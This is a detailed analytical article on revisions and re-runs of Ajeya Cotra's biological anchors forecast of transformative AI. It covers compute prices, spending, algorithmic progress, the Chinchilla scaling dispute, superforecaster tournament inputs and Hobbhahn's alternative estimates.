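The model's original median of about 2052 lies in the slow period, so rerunning the model with only this correction would probably move the median by more than three years. Cotra had already shifted much of the probability in her personal 2022 forecast into the 2030s for other reasons, and the correction makes less difference there. The number of years it adds or removes therefore depends on which of her other changes are made first.

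### Investment in research

The 2020 report extended the trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending as simple lines, and Cotra admitted that she had not put much thought into them. Carl Shulman pointed out that progress in hardware and software depends on how much people invest in research. A forecaster could therefore estimate how much progress a given increase in investment had produced in the past, and use that with a forecast of future investment to estimate the rate of progress.

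Suppose, to use invented numbers, that total investment in chip research had doubled every five years while compute prices halved every 2.5 years. Each doubling of investment would then have halved the price twice. If profits from AI caused investment to double every four years instead, prices would halve every two years. Progress would be faster even if research became no more productive.

Cotra expected that if AI systems had lucrative uses before they became transformative, companies would invest more in hardware and software research than the past trend implied, and both would improve faster than in her model. Early AI systems might also automate parts of AI research, which would add more research effort than companies could get by hiring people. She did not estimate new growth rates to account for these effects. Tom Davidson, whose work she credited, later built a formal model of them.

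How much developers will spend on a single training run is a separate question, and Cotra had become slightly more cautious about it in the near term. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and she thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely than she had thought in 2020.

If the first $1 billion run came two years late and spending then doubled every two years as before, developers would have half as much to spend at each later date until they reached the ceiling. This would set them back by only a little under a year. If they spent only $300 million in 2025, Cotra's conservative forecast, the setback would be about a year and a half.

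Even these figures are based on the assumption that spending never catches up. Cotra based her estimate for 2040 mainly on what large companies could afford. She thought that by then one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model, using its cash and borrowing against its market value. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final training run. That left about $100 billion for the final run, which spending would reach from $1 billion in 2025 by doubling roughly every two years. A poor year for technology shares in 2022 does little to change what the same companies could afford in 2040.

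The argument about research investment depends more heavily on AI making money. Cotra was somewhat surprised that language models had not been commercialised more vigorously over the previous two years, with products that reliably offered more than novelty. When a reader asked for examples, she mentioned personal assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people found more exciting than OpenAI's Codex. She thought that either language models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had believed. She counted the slow commercialisation among her reasons for later dates.

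One commenter suggested another reason for the lack of products: large technology companies might be holding their models back for fear of social harm and a public relations disaster, since making a language model entirely safe would be very hard. If so, the lack of products was poor evidence about what the models could do, though it would still have delayed the revenue that Cotra's investment argument relies on. OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months of her post, and the lack of products soon became a much weaker reason to forecast later dates.

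Of Cotra's inputs, algorithmic progress most needed a new trend. A commenter asked her whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 2.5 years, since newer data reportedly suggested a doubling every year. Someone replied that they had some sympathy with her caution, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model yet performs. Her post allowed for extra investment to speed up progress but did not change the underlying rate. In hindsight, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her inputs for spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but that her rate of algorithmic progress was far too slow.

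### What the new models showed

Models kept improving as they grew larger between 2020 and 2022, but Cotra moved her dates only modestly in response. Her 2020 model already gave an 80% chance that the methods of the time would produce TAI with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. That 80% is the combined weight of all the anchors except evolution. Deep learning progress could have stalled in those two years, and because it did not, she became slightly more confident that those methods would produce TAI with that much compute.

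The change was slight because she already gave the premise an 80% probability. If a false premise meant a 25% chance that progress would visibly stall by 2022, the absence of a stall would raise that to about 84%. Even complete certainty would multiply the probability by only 1.25.

Cotra found it harder to decide how to respond to the benchmarks on which AI systems had improved faster than forecasters predicted. She thought this progress should move her towards earlier dates, but she was very unsure how far, and said that the right adjustment might be larger than she realised. She had no forecast of her own to compare the results with. Her framework starts from the computation in brains, so to predict how well a model of a certain size would write code in 2022, she would have had to ask how well a mouse could do it if people had bred mice for programming over thousands of years. She had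 also not followed particular abilities closely, and on short-term questions she would have deferred to the same forecasters, who had good track records.

The biological anchors model made very few predictions, so little new evidence could be used to update it. Cotra could enter a new price for compute in the spreadsheet immediately, but it had no input for a surprising score on a mathematics test. She had to use her judgement to account for such results in her personal forecast.

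One reader asked whether the model was overfitted to 2020, meaning that it followed that year's latest results so closely that new ones would force it to change. The reader wondered what the model would have looked like with only the information available in 2018, and whether it would have predicted 2020 well. Nobody can score such a model on the arrival of TAI yet, but several of its inputs can be tested this way. One of them, the starting price of compute, had to be corrected by a factor of nearly ten within two years, so the reader had reason to worry about at least that input.

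### The Chinchilla dispute

Cotra's most contested reason for later dates came from Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model. Its developers trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text to find the best way to use a given amount of compute. They concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with one of the study's estimates, but the corrected estimate agrees with those from the study's other methods. The dispute over Cotra's forecast is therefore about what the result implies for a model the size of a brain.

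In Cotra's formula, the amount of data a model needs is proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power α, which she had set at about 0.8. The new result puts α at 1. Doubling the number of parameters therefore requires twice as much data, rather than about 1.7 times as much, and four times as much compute, rather than about 3.5 times.

The difference grows with model size. A commenter in *link training compute optimal large language models*, an online discussion of the DeepMind study, calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current models would need 100,000^0.2, or 10, times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, and that TAI would come a few years later for anyone who relies on the neural network anchors. By the arithmetic above, the delay would be about three years, which almost exactly cancels the correction to FLOP per dollar. For a model only 1,000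 times larger, the factor is about 4.

The effect on Cotra's actual forecast was probably smaller, because she had already allowed for something like the Chinchilla result. A participant in the same discussion checked her report and found that she had used a broad distribution for how data needs grow with model size, with substantial weight on proportional or faster growth.

Several readers objected to the direction of the change. They pointed out that the old way of training still works as well as it did and that developers now also have a better one, and asked how TAI could then require more compute. Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had received only about 6% of the compute that would have been best for its size. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and about four times as much training data, and it performed better with the same compute. The study's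 method therefore needs less compute to reach any given level of performance.

The two answers differ because one fixes the size of the model and the other fixes its performance. Cotra set the size by reference to the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size would need. Under the new result it needs more data, so the compute requirement rises. If performance is fixed instead, developers can now reach the same level with less compute, so the requirement falls. As a commenter in *link training compute optimal large language models* observed, transformative AI arrives in Cotra's forecast only once developers can train a model that uses enough compute to run, however good models that use less become in the meantime.

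Much of the argument therefore depended on whether a transformative model has to be as large as a brain. One commenter thought biology was a misleading guide, because data are very hard for an animal to get. To get twice as much, it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Large brains may have evolved to make the most of limited experience, and an AI developer with plenty of data could perhaps match their performance with a much smaller network.

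Another commenter agreed that a smaller network can reach the same ability if it trains for longer, but replied that the larger one will learn faster from anything new. Faster learning matters most if a transformative model must pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently. Cotra had just concluded that the first such models might not need to, so the reply is weaker if she is right.

Someone else pointed out that a newborn's brain is not a blank slate. If evolution counts as part of its training, the brain has had an enormous amount of data for its size, and the comparison with AI models reverses. The reply was that the genome contains far too little information to specify a brain's synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. The commenters did not settle the question, and nobody had measured how a brain's performance would change with more neurons or a longer childhood.

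The effect on timelines also depends on why developers had given their models so little data. If they were just following earlier research that overrated model size, they could easily correct the mistake. But if data are harder to increase than parameters, a result that makes data more important could delay TAI. One commenter expected the data shortage to feel much less pressing by 2025, because developers now had a strong reason to look for methods that use data more efficiently.

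The readers had the stronger argument about when TAI will arrive. Unless data run short, finding a way to reach the same performance with less compute cannot be a reason to expect that performance later. Cotra's model treats such a discovery as algorithmic progress, and a re-run that raised α without including this gain would count only the part of the finding that pushes the forecast later. Her position still has some merit, because she had assumed that a brain-sized model trained on the smaller amount of data would be transformative. The study gave her a reason to think that such a model would fall short of what its size allowed. How much this matters depends on how far she trusted the comparison with the brain. One reader argued that she should treat it as a loose starting point and rely more on the observed progress of AI systems.

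### Claims that Cotra still rejected

Cotra thought her new forecast might be near the median among the people she spent most time with, though it could still have been later than theirs. She still rejected several ideas that often accompany short timelines, including the sudden jump in generality discussed earlier. She expected techniques already in wide use to remain important, including some that not everyone would call pure deep learning. She thought transformative AI might well resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, or RETRO, a language model that looks up relevant text in a database.

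She also did not expect TAI to be cheap. She gave about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that the company that developed it would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies. She considered both more likely than before, because an earlier date leaves less time for budgets to grow, and so found it more attractive to bet a career or investments on them. She thought it much more plausible that a small laboratory would become a very large company before developing TAI.

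The 15% is barely consistent with the rest of her forecast. On her 2020 path, spending on the largest training run passes $10 billion in late 2031, so TAI that arrived before then would have to cost less than that. Her probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036 imply a roughly 20% chance of TAI by late 2031. The gap between 15% and 20% is well within the precision she claimed for her numbers, but her doubts about a $1 billion run by 2025 widen it slightly.

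Cotra disagreed with people who thought the world was approaching a "point of no return", after which nobody could prevent a disaster from AI. One reader expected the first popular AI product to mark that point, because it would show whether the market preferred capability or safety. Cotra was not sure what the term meant, but she thought people could still do a good deal after such a product appeared, including research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. She thought changing course would become steadily harder, but that even very late some measures could technically help, such as shutting down all the data centres.

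## A re-run with superforecasters' inputs: a median near 2090

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, re-ran Cotra's spreadsheet with inputs from a forecasting tournament. The median moved to about 2090, nearly forty years later than with Cotra's own inputs. Cotra had not re-run the spreadsheet for her 2022 revision.

### The tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants worked in teams, argued in writing and summarised their reasons for each forecast. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

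Three of the 172 questions come close to inputs of Cotra's model. One was about the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was about the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment by the same dates. The third was about how much less compute would be needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, by 2024 and 2030. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

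The institute used the group's median answers as starting values and calculated growth rates from how those answers changed between years. For example, the superforecasters expected the largest experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, that cost would reach only about $300 million by the end of 2050.

No question covered how much compute a transformative model would need, so the institute kept Cotra's 2020 distribution for it. The institute also kept her caps on algorithmic gains and her ceiling on spending. The table compares the other inputs.

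| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2020 report) or 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022 correction), for 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷, for 2024 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion, for 2025 | $35 million, for 2024 | $10 million to $70 million |
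| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with these inputs, the spreadsheet gives the following probabilities that somebody can afford the necessary compute.

| By | Cotra's 2020 inputs | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
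|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | About 2052 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

Each forecaster gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 5% chance that the true value would lie below the low one and a 5% chance that it would lie above the high one. For the most aggressive run, the institute combined the group's low estimate of hardware prices with its high estimates of spending and algorithmic progress, and for the most conservative run it did the reverse. It treats the range between the two results as roughly a 90% confidence interval. This range probably overstates the uncertainty from these inputs, because all of them would have to miss in the same direction at once to reach either end. The full uncertainty about when TAI will arrive is larger than the range shows, because the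 runs include no new uncertainty about the compute requirement.

The experts' forecasts were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but led to similar dates. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a higher probability than Cotra's, about 51% by 2050. Between 14 and 21 experts answered these questions, and only five or six of them specialised in AI, so the tournament is weak evidence of what AI researchers expected.

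### Why similar growth rates give such different dates

The superforecasters expected slower growth in hardware and spending than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress. If the three growth rates are simply added up, the two forecasts look much alike. The superforecasters' inputs give

1/4.1 + 1/8.4 + 1/1.6 ≈ 0.99 doublings per year

and Cotra's give about 1.13. A difference of that size should not move a median by nearly forty years.

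The superforecasters started with less compute. At 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra's 2020 inputs allow 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 16 times as much. All of that difference comes from spending, since the superforecasters' inputs started with more FLOP per dollar than her 2020 report did. But a factor of 16 is four doublings, which at about one doubling a year would delay the date by only four years.

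The caps on algorithmic gains matter more. With a halving time of 1.6 years, the medium horizon anchor reaches its cap of three orders of magnitude after 16 years, in 2041. After that, affordable compute under the superforecasters' inputs grows only through cheaper hardware and larger budgets, which together add 0.36 doublings a year, compared with 0.8 under Cotra's hardware and spending inputs.

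A simplified version of the spreadsheet shows how much each explanation contributes. It uses a single compute requirement, the medium horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The anchors with lower requirements have a combined weight of 35%, and the lower half of the medium horizon anchor adds 15%, so this requirement is close to the middle of the whole distribution. All growth starts in 2025, as in the institute's spreadsheet.

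| Inputs | Year in which the medium horizon median becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 inputs | 2045 |
| Superforecasters' inputs | 2081 |
| The same, with Cotra's starting point | 2070 |
| The same, with no cap on algorithmic gains | 2056 |
| The same, with Cotra's starting point and no cap | 2051 |
| The same, with Cotra's price halving time (2.5 years) | 2064 |
| The same, with Cotra's spending doubling time (2.5 years) | 2056 |
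| The same, with Cotra's algorithmic halving time for this anchor (2 years) | 2081 |

The first two dates are several years earlier than the full spreadsheet's medians of about 2052 and 2090, but the gap between them is almost the same, at 36 years. Removing the cap narrows the gap by 25 years. The lower starting point accounts for 11 years with the cap and only about four without it, because four doublings take much longer to make up when compute grows slowly. The remaining six years or so come from a real difference in growth. For the medium horizon anchor, Cotra assumed a halving time of two years, which brings her total to 1.3 doublings a year.

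The cap on algorithmic gains makes no difference to Cotra's own date, because on her inputs the gains reach it in 2045, the year in which the training run becomes affordable anyway. On the superforecasters' inputs, they reach it forty years before the run becomes affordable in 2081, so better algorithms contribute ten doublings over the whole period, however quickly they arrive. Adding up yearly growth rates obscures this limit because it treats all three kinds of growth as if they lasted equally long.

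A check by the institute supports this. Cotra had assumed that progress towards a transformative model would be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. The institute guessed that she had multiplied the halving times by about 1.7, and applied the same factor to the superforecasters' figure, raising it from 1.6 to about 2.7 years. This cut the total growth rate by a quarter, to 0.73 doublings a year, but hardly changed the model's output. The institute also found that most of the difference between the forecasts came from the price halving time and the spending doubling time, with spending the largest single factor. In the simplified version, Cotra's spending growth alone brings the date forward by 25 years.

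The median of 2090 therefore depends on both the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's caps, which none of the tournament's questions covered. A date calculated without the caps would also rest on assumptions beyond the superforecasters' forecasts. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP by 2056 would require algorithms to improve more than 500,000-fold, at a rate that the superforecasters forecast only for image classifiers and only up to 2030.

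The date also depends on the distribution for how much training compute TAI requires. On the superforecasters' inputs, the lifetime anchor's median requirement would become affordable in about 2034 and the short horizon anchor's in about 2058. The GPT-N anchor, to which Cotra gave significant weight in 2022, would become affordable in the early 2040s. The institute warned that its inputs are consistent with very short timelines for anyone who thinks training TAI takes much less compute. The re-run kept the 2020 distribution, so its result should be compared with Cotra's 2020 median rather than her later median of 2040, which was earlier mostly because she had changed the requirement.

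### How well the questions fitted the model

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched one of Cotra's inputs. The hardware question concerned a chip's retail price at release, not the lower price large companies pay. The institute thought this would explain most of the gap between 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and her corrected figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸. The question also left out the gains specific to machine learning that Cotra had included in her price trend.

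Some of the disagreement about prices was genuine. Cotra expected technologies such as optical computing to keep reducing prices in the long run. The superforecasters who predicted higher prices argued that the decline had slowed since 2010 and that chips might be approaching physical limits. They also mentioned the risk of a war over Taiwan.

For the largest training run, the superforecasters' date was a year earlier than Cotra's. She also assumed that companies do not release the models from their most expensive runs, and that these runs cost two to eight times as much as the published ones. The question covered unreleased models, but the forecasters did not mention them in their written reasons. If they overlooked such models, correcting for this would raise their figure to between $70 million and $280 million. The upper end is close to the $300 million in Cotra's conservative forecast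 but well below $1 billion.

The slow growth in spending that forecasters predicted is harder to explain by the wording of the questions. Cotra worked backwards from what a large company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model. Many of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Others thought that recent spending had been partly motivated by status. Forecasters arguing for higher spending pointed to the value AI would create and the competition between rich companies.

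A doubling time of 8.4 years for spending is much slower than the historical trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, found in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that costs had grown by about 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly a tripling. It projected that the compute for the most expensive run would first cost more than $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. On the superforecasters' median path, the largest run in 2040 costs about $130 million. Some slowdown was reasonable to expect, since no company can triple its spending every year for long, and Cotra's inputs include one too. But hers begins at $1 billion, while the superforecasters' begins at $35 million, a sum that large technology companies could easily exceed.

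The question about algorithms fitted the model worst. It covered a single narrow benchmark and dates no later than 2030, but the re-run uses the answer until 2100. The re-run also applies one rate to all six anchors, whereas Cotra chose a separate rate for each. Because of the caps, this input affects the median least.

### The superforecasters' own views

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The institute thought the superforecasters were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions, especially its requirement distribution.

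In the survey, AI counted as transformative if world output in some year was more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra described an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. The superforecasters therefore gave only a 3.75% chance of meeting a lower threshold than Cotra's. Part of the gap between 3.75% and 35% may reflect the difference between affording the compute and having the AI, but a nearly tenfold gap suggests that they rejected the framework or doubted that any AI would make the economy grow so fast.

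The superforecasters' answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI) suggest that doubts about economic growth explain much of the difference between their forecasts and the re-run. In the same survey, they gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar and the institute report median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The re-run gives almost the same probability by 2050 (20%) but a lower one by 2100 (60%). Whether the superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the re-run therefore depends on whether "advanced" refers to what the AI can do or to economic growth.

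The survey answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for 2070. The experts gave 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. About 26% of the superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey is good evidence that most superforecasters thought explosive growth unlikely in the next few decades, but the exact percentages mean little.

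### What had already failed by 2023

When the institute published the re-run in July 2023, two of the superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2024 were already wrong. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar already bought more FLOP than the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's forecast was inaccurate too, but the institute concluded that her 2022 figure would prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. Some forecasters had mistakenly relied on old data, so they predicted future prices higher than those buyers were already paying.

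The largest training run had also already cost more than the superforecasters' figure of $35 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the tournament's forecasts with inputs to another Epoch AI model, gives Epoch's figure as $60 million. It lists yearly spending growth as 34% to 91% for Epoch and 6% to 11% for the superforecasters. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run so far, so in 2023 it was unclear whose forecast would be closer. The institute found it striking that the superforecasters had been proved wrong so early, since they made their forecasts after Cotra did and for an earlier date.

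Correcting these two starting values would change the re-run only modestly. In the simplified version, using $60 million instead of $35 million makes the date about two years earlier, and using Cotra's corrected price makes it almost seven years earlier. The errors cast more doubt on the growth rates, which the institute calculated from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. If the largest run had already cost $60 million in 2023 and would still cost only $300 million in 2050, spending would have to grow even more slowly than the superforecasters' inputs assume. More plausibly, their figure for 2050 was also too low.

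Discussion during the tournament did not correct the error. The experts began with much higher forecasts of 2030 spending than the superforecasters but lowered them after hearing the arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

Epoch AI had estimated in December 2022 that algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement about every nine months, faster than either forecast. The institute did not count this gap as a failure of the forecasts, because Epoch's estimate came from past data and both forecasts extend to 2100.

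### The later scoring of the tournament

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 questions whose outcomes it knew by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. AI systems' results on MATH and MMLU had already surprised forecasters by the time of Cotra's revision in August 2022.

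| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These questions concern what AI systems can do, so they do not test the re-run's inputs directly, but they show that the early misses on compute were part of a wider pattern. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

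Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well here partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. For spending on training runs, though, even a much weaker version of the past trend would have given faster growth than a doubling every 8.4 years.

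The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so the scores can't be used to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason to doubt their slow inputs, but it does not show that any particular date for TAI is right.

### The institute's 2026 panel

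The institute's more recent forecasts are considerably earlier than the re-run's. It now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them a question about AGI. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

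In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The condition is easy to lose when people quote the date. An 80% chance that AGI comes this century and a 50% chance that it then comes by 2050 make about 40% by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

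These dates are hard to compare with 2090 because the panel was asked about a demanding level of ability, while the re-run estimates when somebody can afford a certain amount of compute. The closest earlier figure is the 20.5% probability that the tournament's superforecasters gave to AGI by 2050. The panel's superforecasters now give roughly twice that for an earlier year, though the definition is different and the two groups may not contain the same people.

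The panel's superforecasters also changed their views over a shorter period. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked superforecasters and experts to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

Their short-term forecasts may still be too cautious. Both groups predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The figures come from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The medians were 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

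## Hobbhahn's re-run: a median of 2036

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, adapted the code of Cotra's model and got a median of about 2036. His median is sixteen years earlier than hers, while the superforecasters' inputs give one nearly forty years later than hers. Hobbhahn is an AI safety researcher who has also worked with Epoch AI. He listed his disagreements with the 2020 report before changing the model, and wrote that he would have argued for a later date if they had led to one. All but one of his changes to the inputs moved the date earlier.

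Hobbhahn published three versions. The "aggressive" and "best guess" versions are re-runs of the model. The "independent impression" is his personal view, for which he adjusted the inputs to account for considerations the model leaves out.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Independent impression | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
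| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 3 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's FLOP per second, relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.6 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Weight: lifetime | 5% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Weight: short horizon | 20% | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight: genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight: medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 35% | 20% |
| Weight: long horizon | 15% | 13% | 17% | 10% |
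| Weight: evolution | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% probability by | 2032 | 2028 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 50% probability by | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% probability by | 2085 | 2058 | 2052 | 2038 |

The dates refer to when somebody could afford the compute. Hobbhahn guessed that it might take up to four more years to design and train the model and for it to affect the economy, so his best guess implies a median arrival between 2036 and 2040. He expected AI to become dangerous sooner, because causing severe harm takes less ability than transforming the economy. He would not have been very surprised if the AI systems of 2033 caused more than $100 billion of damage.

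### A model that computes less than a brain

Hobbhahn's best guess is that a transformative model would compute about a third as fast as a brain, while Cotra's estimate is ten times as fast. He argued that humans learn under limits that do not apply to computers. A person gets only one lifetime of data and cannot learn from many streams of experience in parallel, so brains may have grown larger than they would need to be with more data. Brains also have to run on little energy, though he acknowledged that this could mean they are already very efficient, which would weaken his case.

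The change reduces a model's speed by a factor of about 32. If the number of parameters falls in proportion, the amount of training data falls by a factor of about 16 under Cotra's formula, so the training run takes about 500 times less compute.

This saving partly conflicts with the argument for it. Hobbhahn thinks a small model can match a brain because it can learn from more data, but under the formula a small model trains on less data than a large one. If the amount of data stayed the same, the saving would be only 32-fold. In his defence, even the reduced amount is far more than any person experiences. Cotra's median model needed about 22 trillion data points, and a sixteenth of that is about 1.4 trillion, while a person reaches peak productivity after roughly a billion seconds.

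As in the Chinchilla dispute, the smaller model is easier to defend if the first transformative systems can learn their work inefficiently from many examples, as Cotra had come to believe they could.

### Faster algorithms and slower hardware

Hobbhahn's best guess is that algorithms improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in Cotra's model. His fastest rate, which halves compute requirements every 1.3 years, almost exactly matches the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured, so he mostly removed Cotra's allowance for slower progress towards a transformative model.

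He gave several reasons. Progress seemed faster in transformers, the networks behind modern language models, than in the image models that Cotra's evidence came from. He also thought the usual estimates left out what he called "software for hardware": specialised chips such as Google's TPUs, the programs that run on them, compilers, and libraries such as PyTorch that researchers use to build networks. Finally, AI had begun to improve AI, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices. He considered this loop crucial to timelines, but Cotra's model can represent it only as a faster fixed rate of progress.

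The argument about software for hardware risks counting some gains twice. A better chip makes each FLOP cheaper, and a better compiler lets a chip run closer to its top speed, but neither reduces the number of FLOP training takes. Cotra's model already includes these gains in FLOP per dollar. The risk is smaller in the best guess version because Hobbhahn also slowed the fall in compute prices, the one change that made his date later.

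Later estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are higher still. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. However, they could trace less than a hundredfold gain to particular innovations.

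### The evolution and genome anchors

In the best guess version, the evolution and genome anchors together lose 16 percentage points. Hobbhahn argued that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is much more efficient than natural selection. Developers can also build human knowledge into a model, so training can skip much of the search that evolution required. He rejected the genome anchor because he saw no plausible way to translate bytes in a genome into parameters in a network.

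Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of the evolution anchor, including several that would raise its compute estimate. Rerunning evolution would require simulating an environment as well as the animals' brains. They estimated that running the hardware for Minecraft, or for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, for a billion years would add at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside the anchor's 10⁴¹. But that covers only one such simulation, and the anchor assumes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, so a world detailed enough for all of them could require far more compute.

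Another criticism is that human intelligence may have required several very improbable steps, and observers exist only on planets where those steps happened. Earth's history would then understate how much computation evolution usually needs, by up to six orders of magnitude on Ege Erdil's estimate. However, Erdil also argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. If so, they probably did not depend on a rare step, and the anchor needs no such correction.

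Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated an upper bound for the anchor. They built on Erdil's idea of starting from the energy that reaches the Earth, and asked how much computation it could support at the efficiency of a human body. Their answer was about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

The body's efficiency alone cannot produce such a low number. Their review puts the Earth's energy budget at about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, or 4 × 10³³ over a billion years. A body that uses about 100 watts and whose brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, which would give a total of 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Further assumptions must therefore reduce the result about two-million-fold, and the bound is reliable only if those assumptions are. Ahuja and Schmidt warned that converting energy into FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed.

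The choice hardly affects the median. Even a fivefold reduction leaves the evolution anchor's compute requirement far above what anyone could afford in the 2030s or 2040s, so the anchor's weight mainly affects the chance of TAI late in the century.

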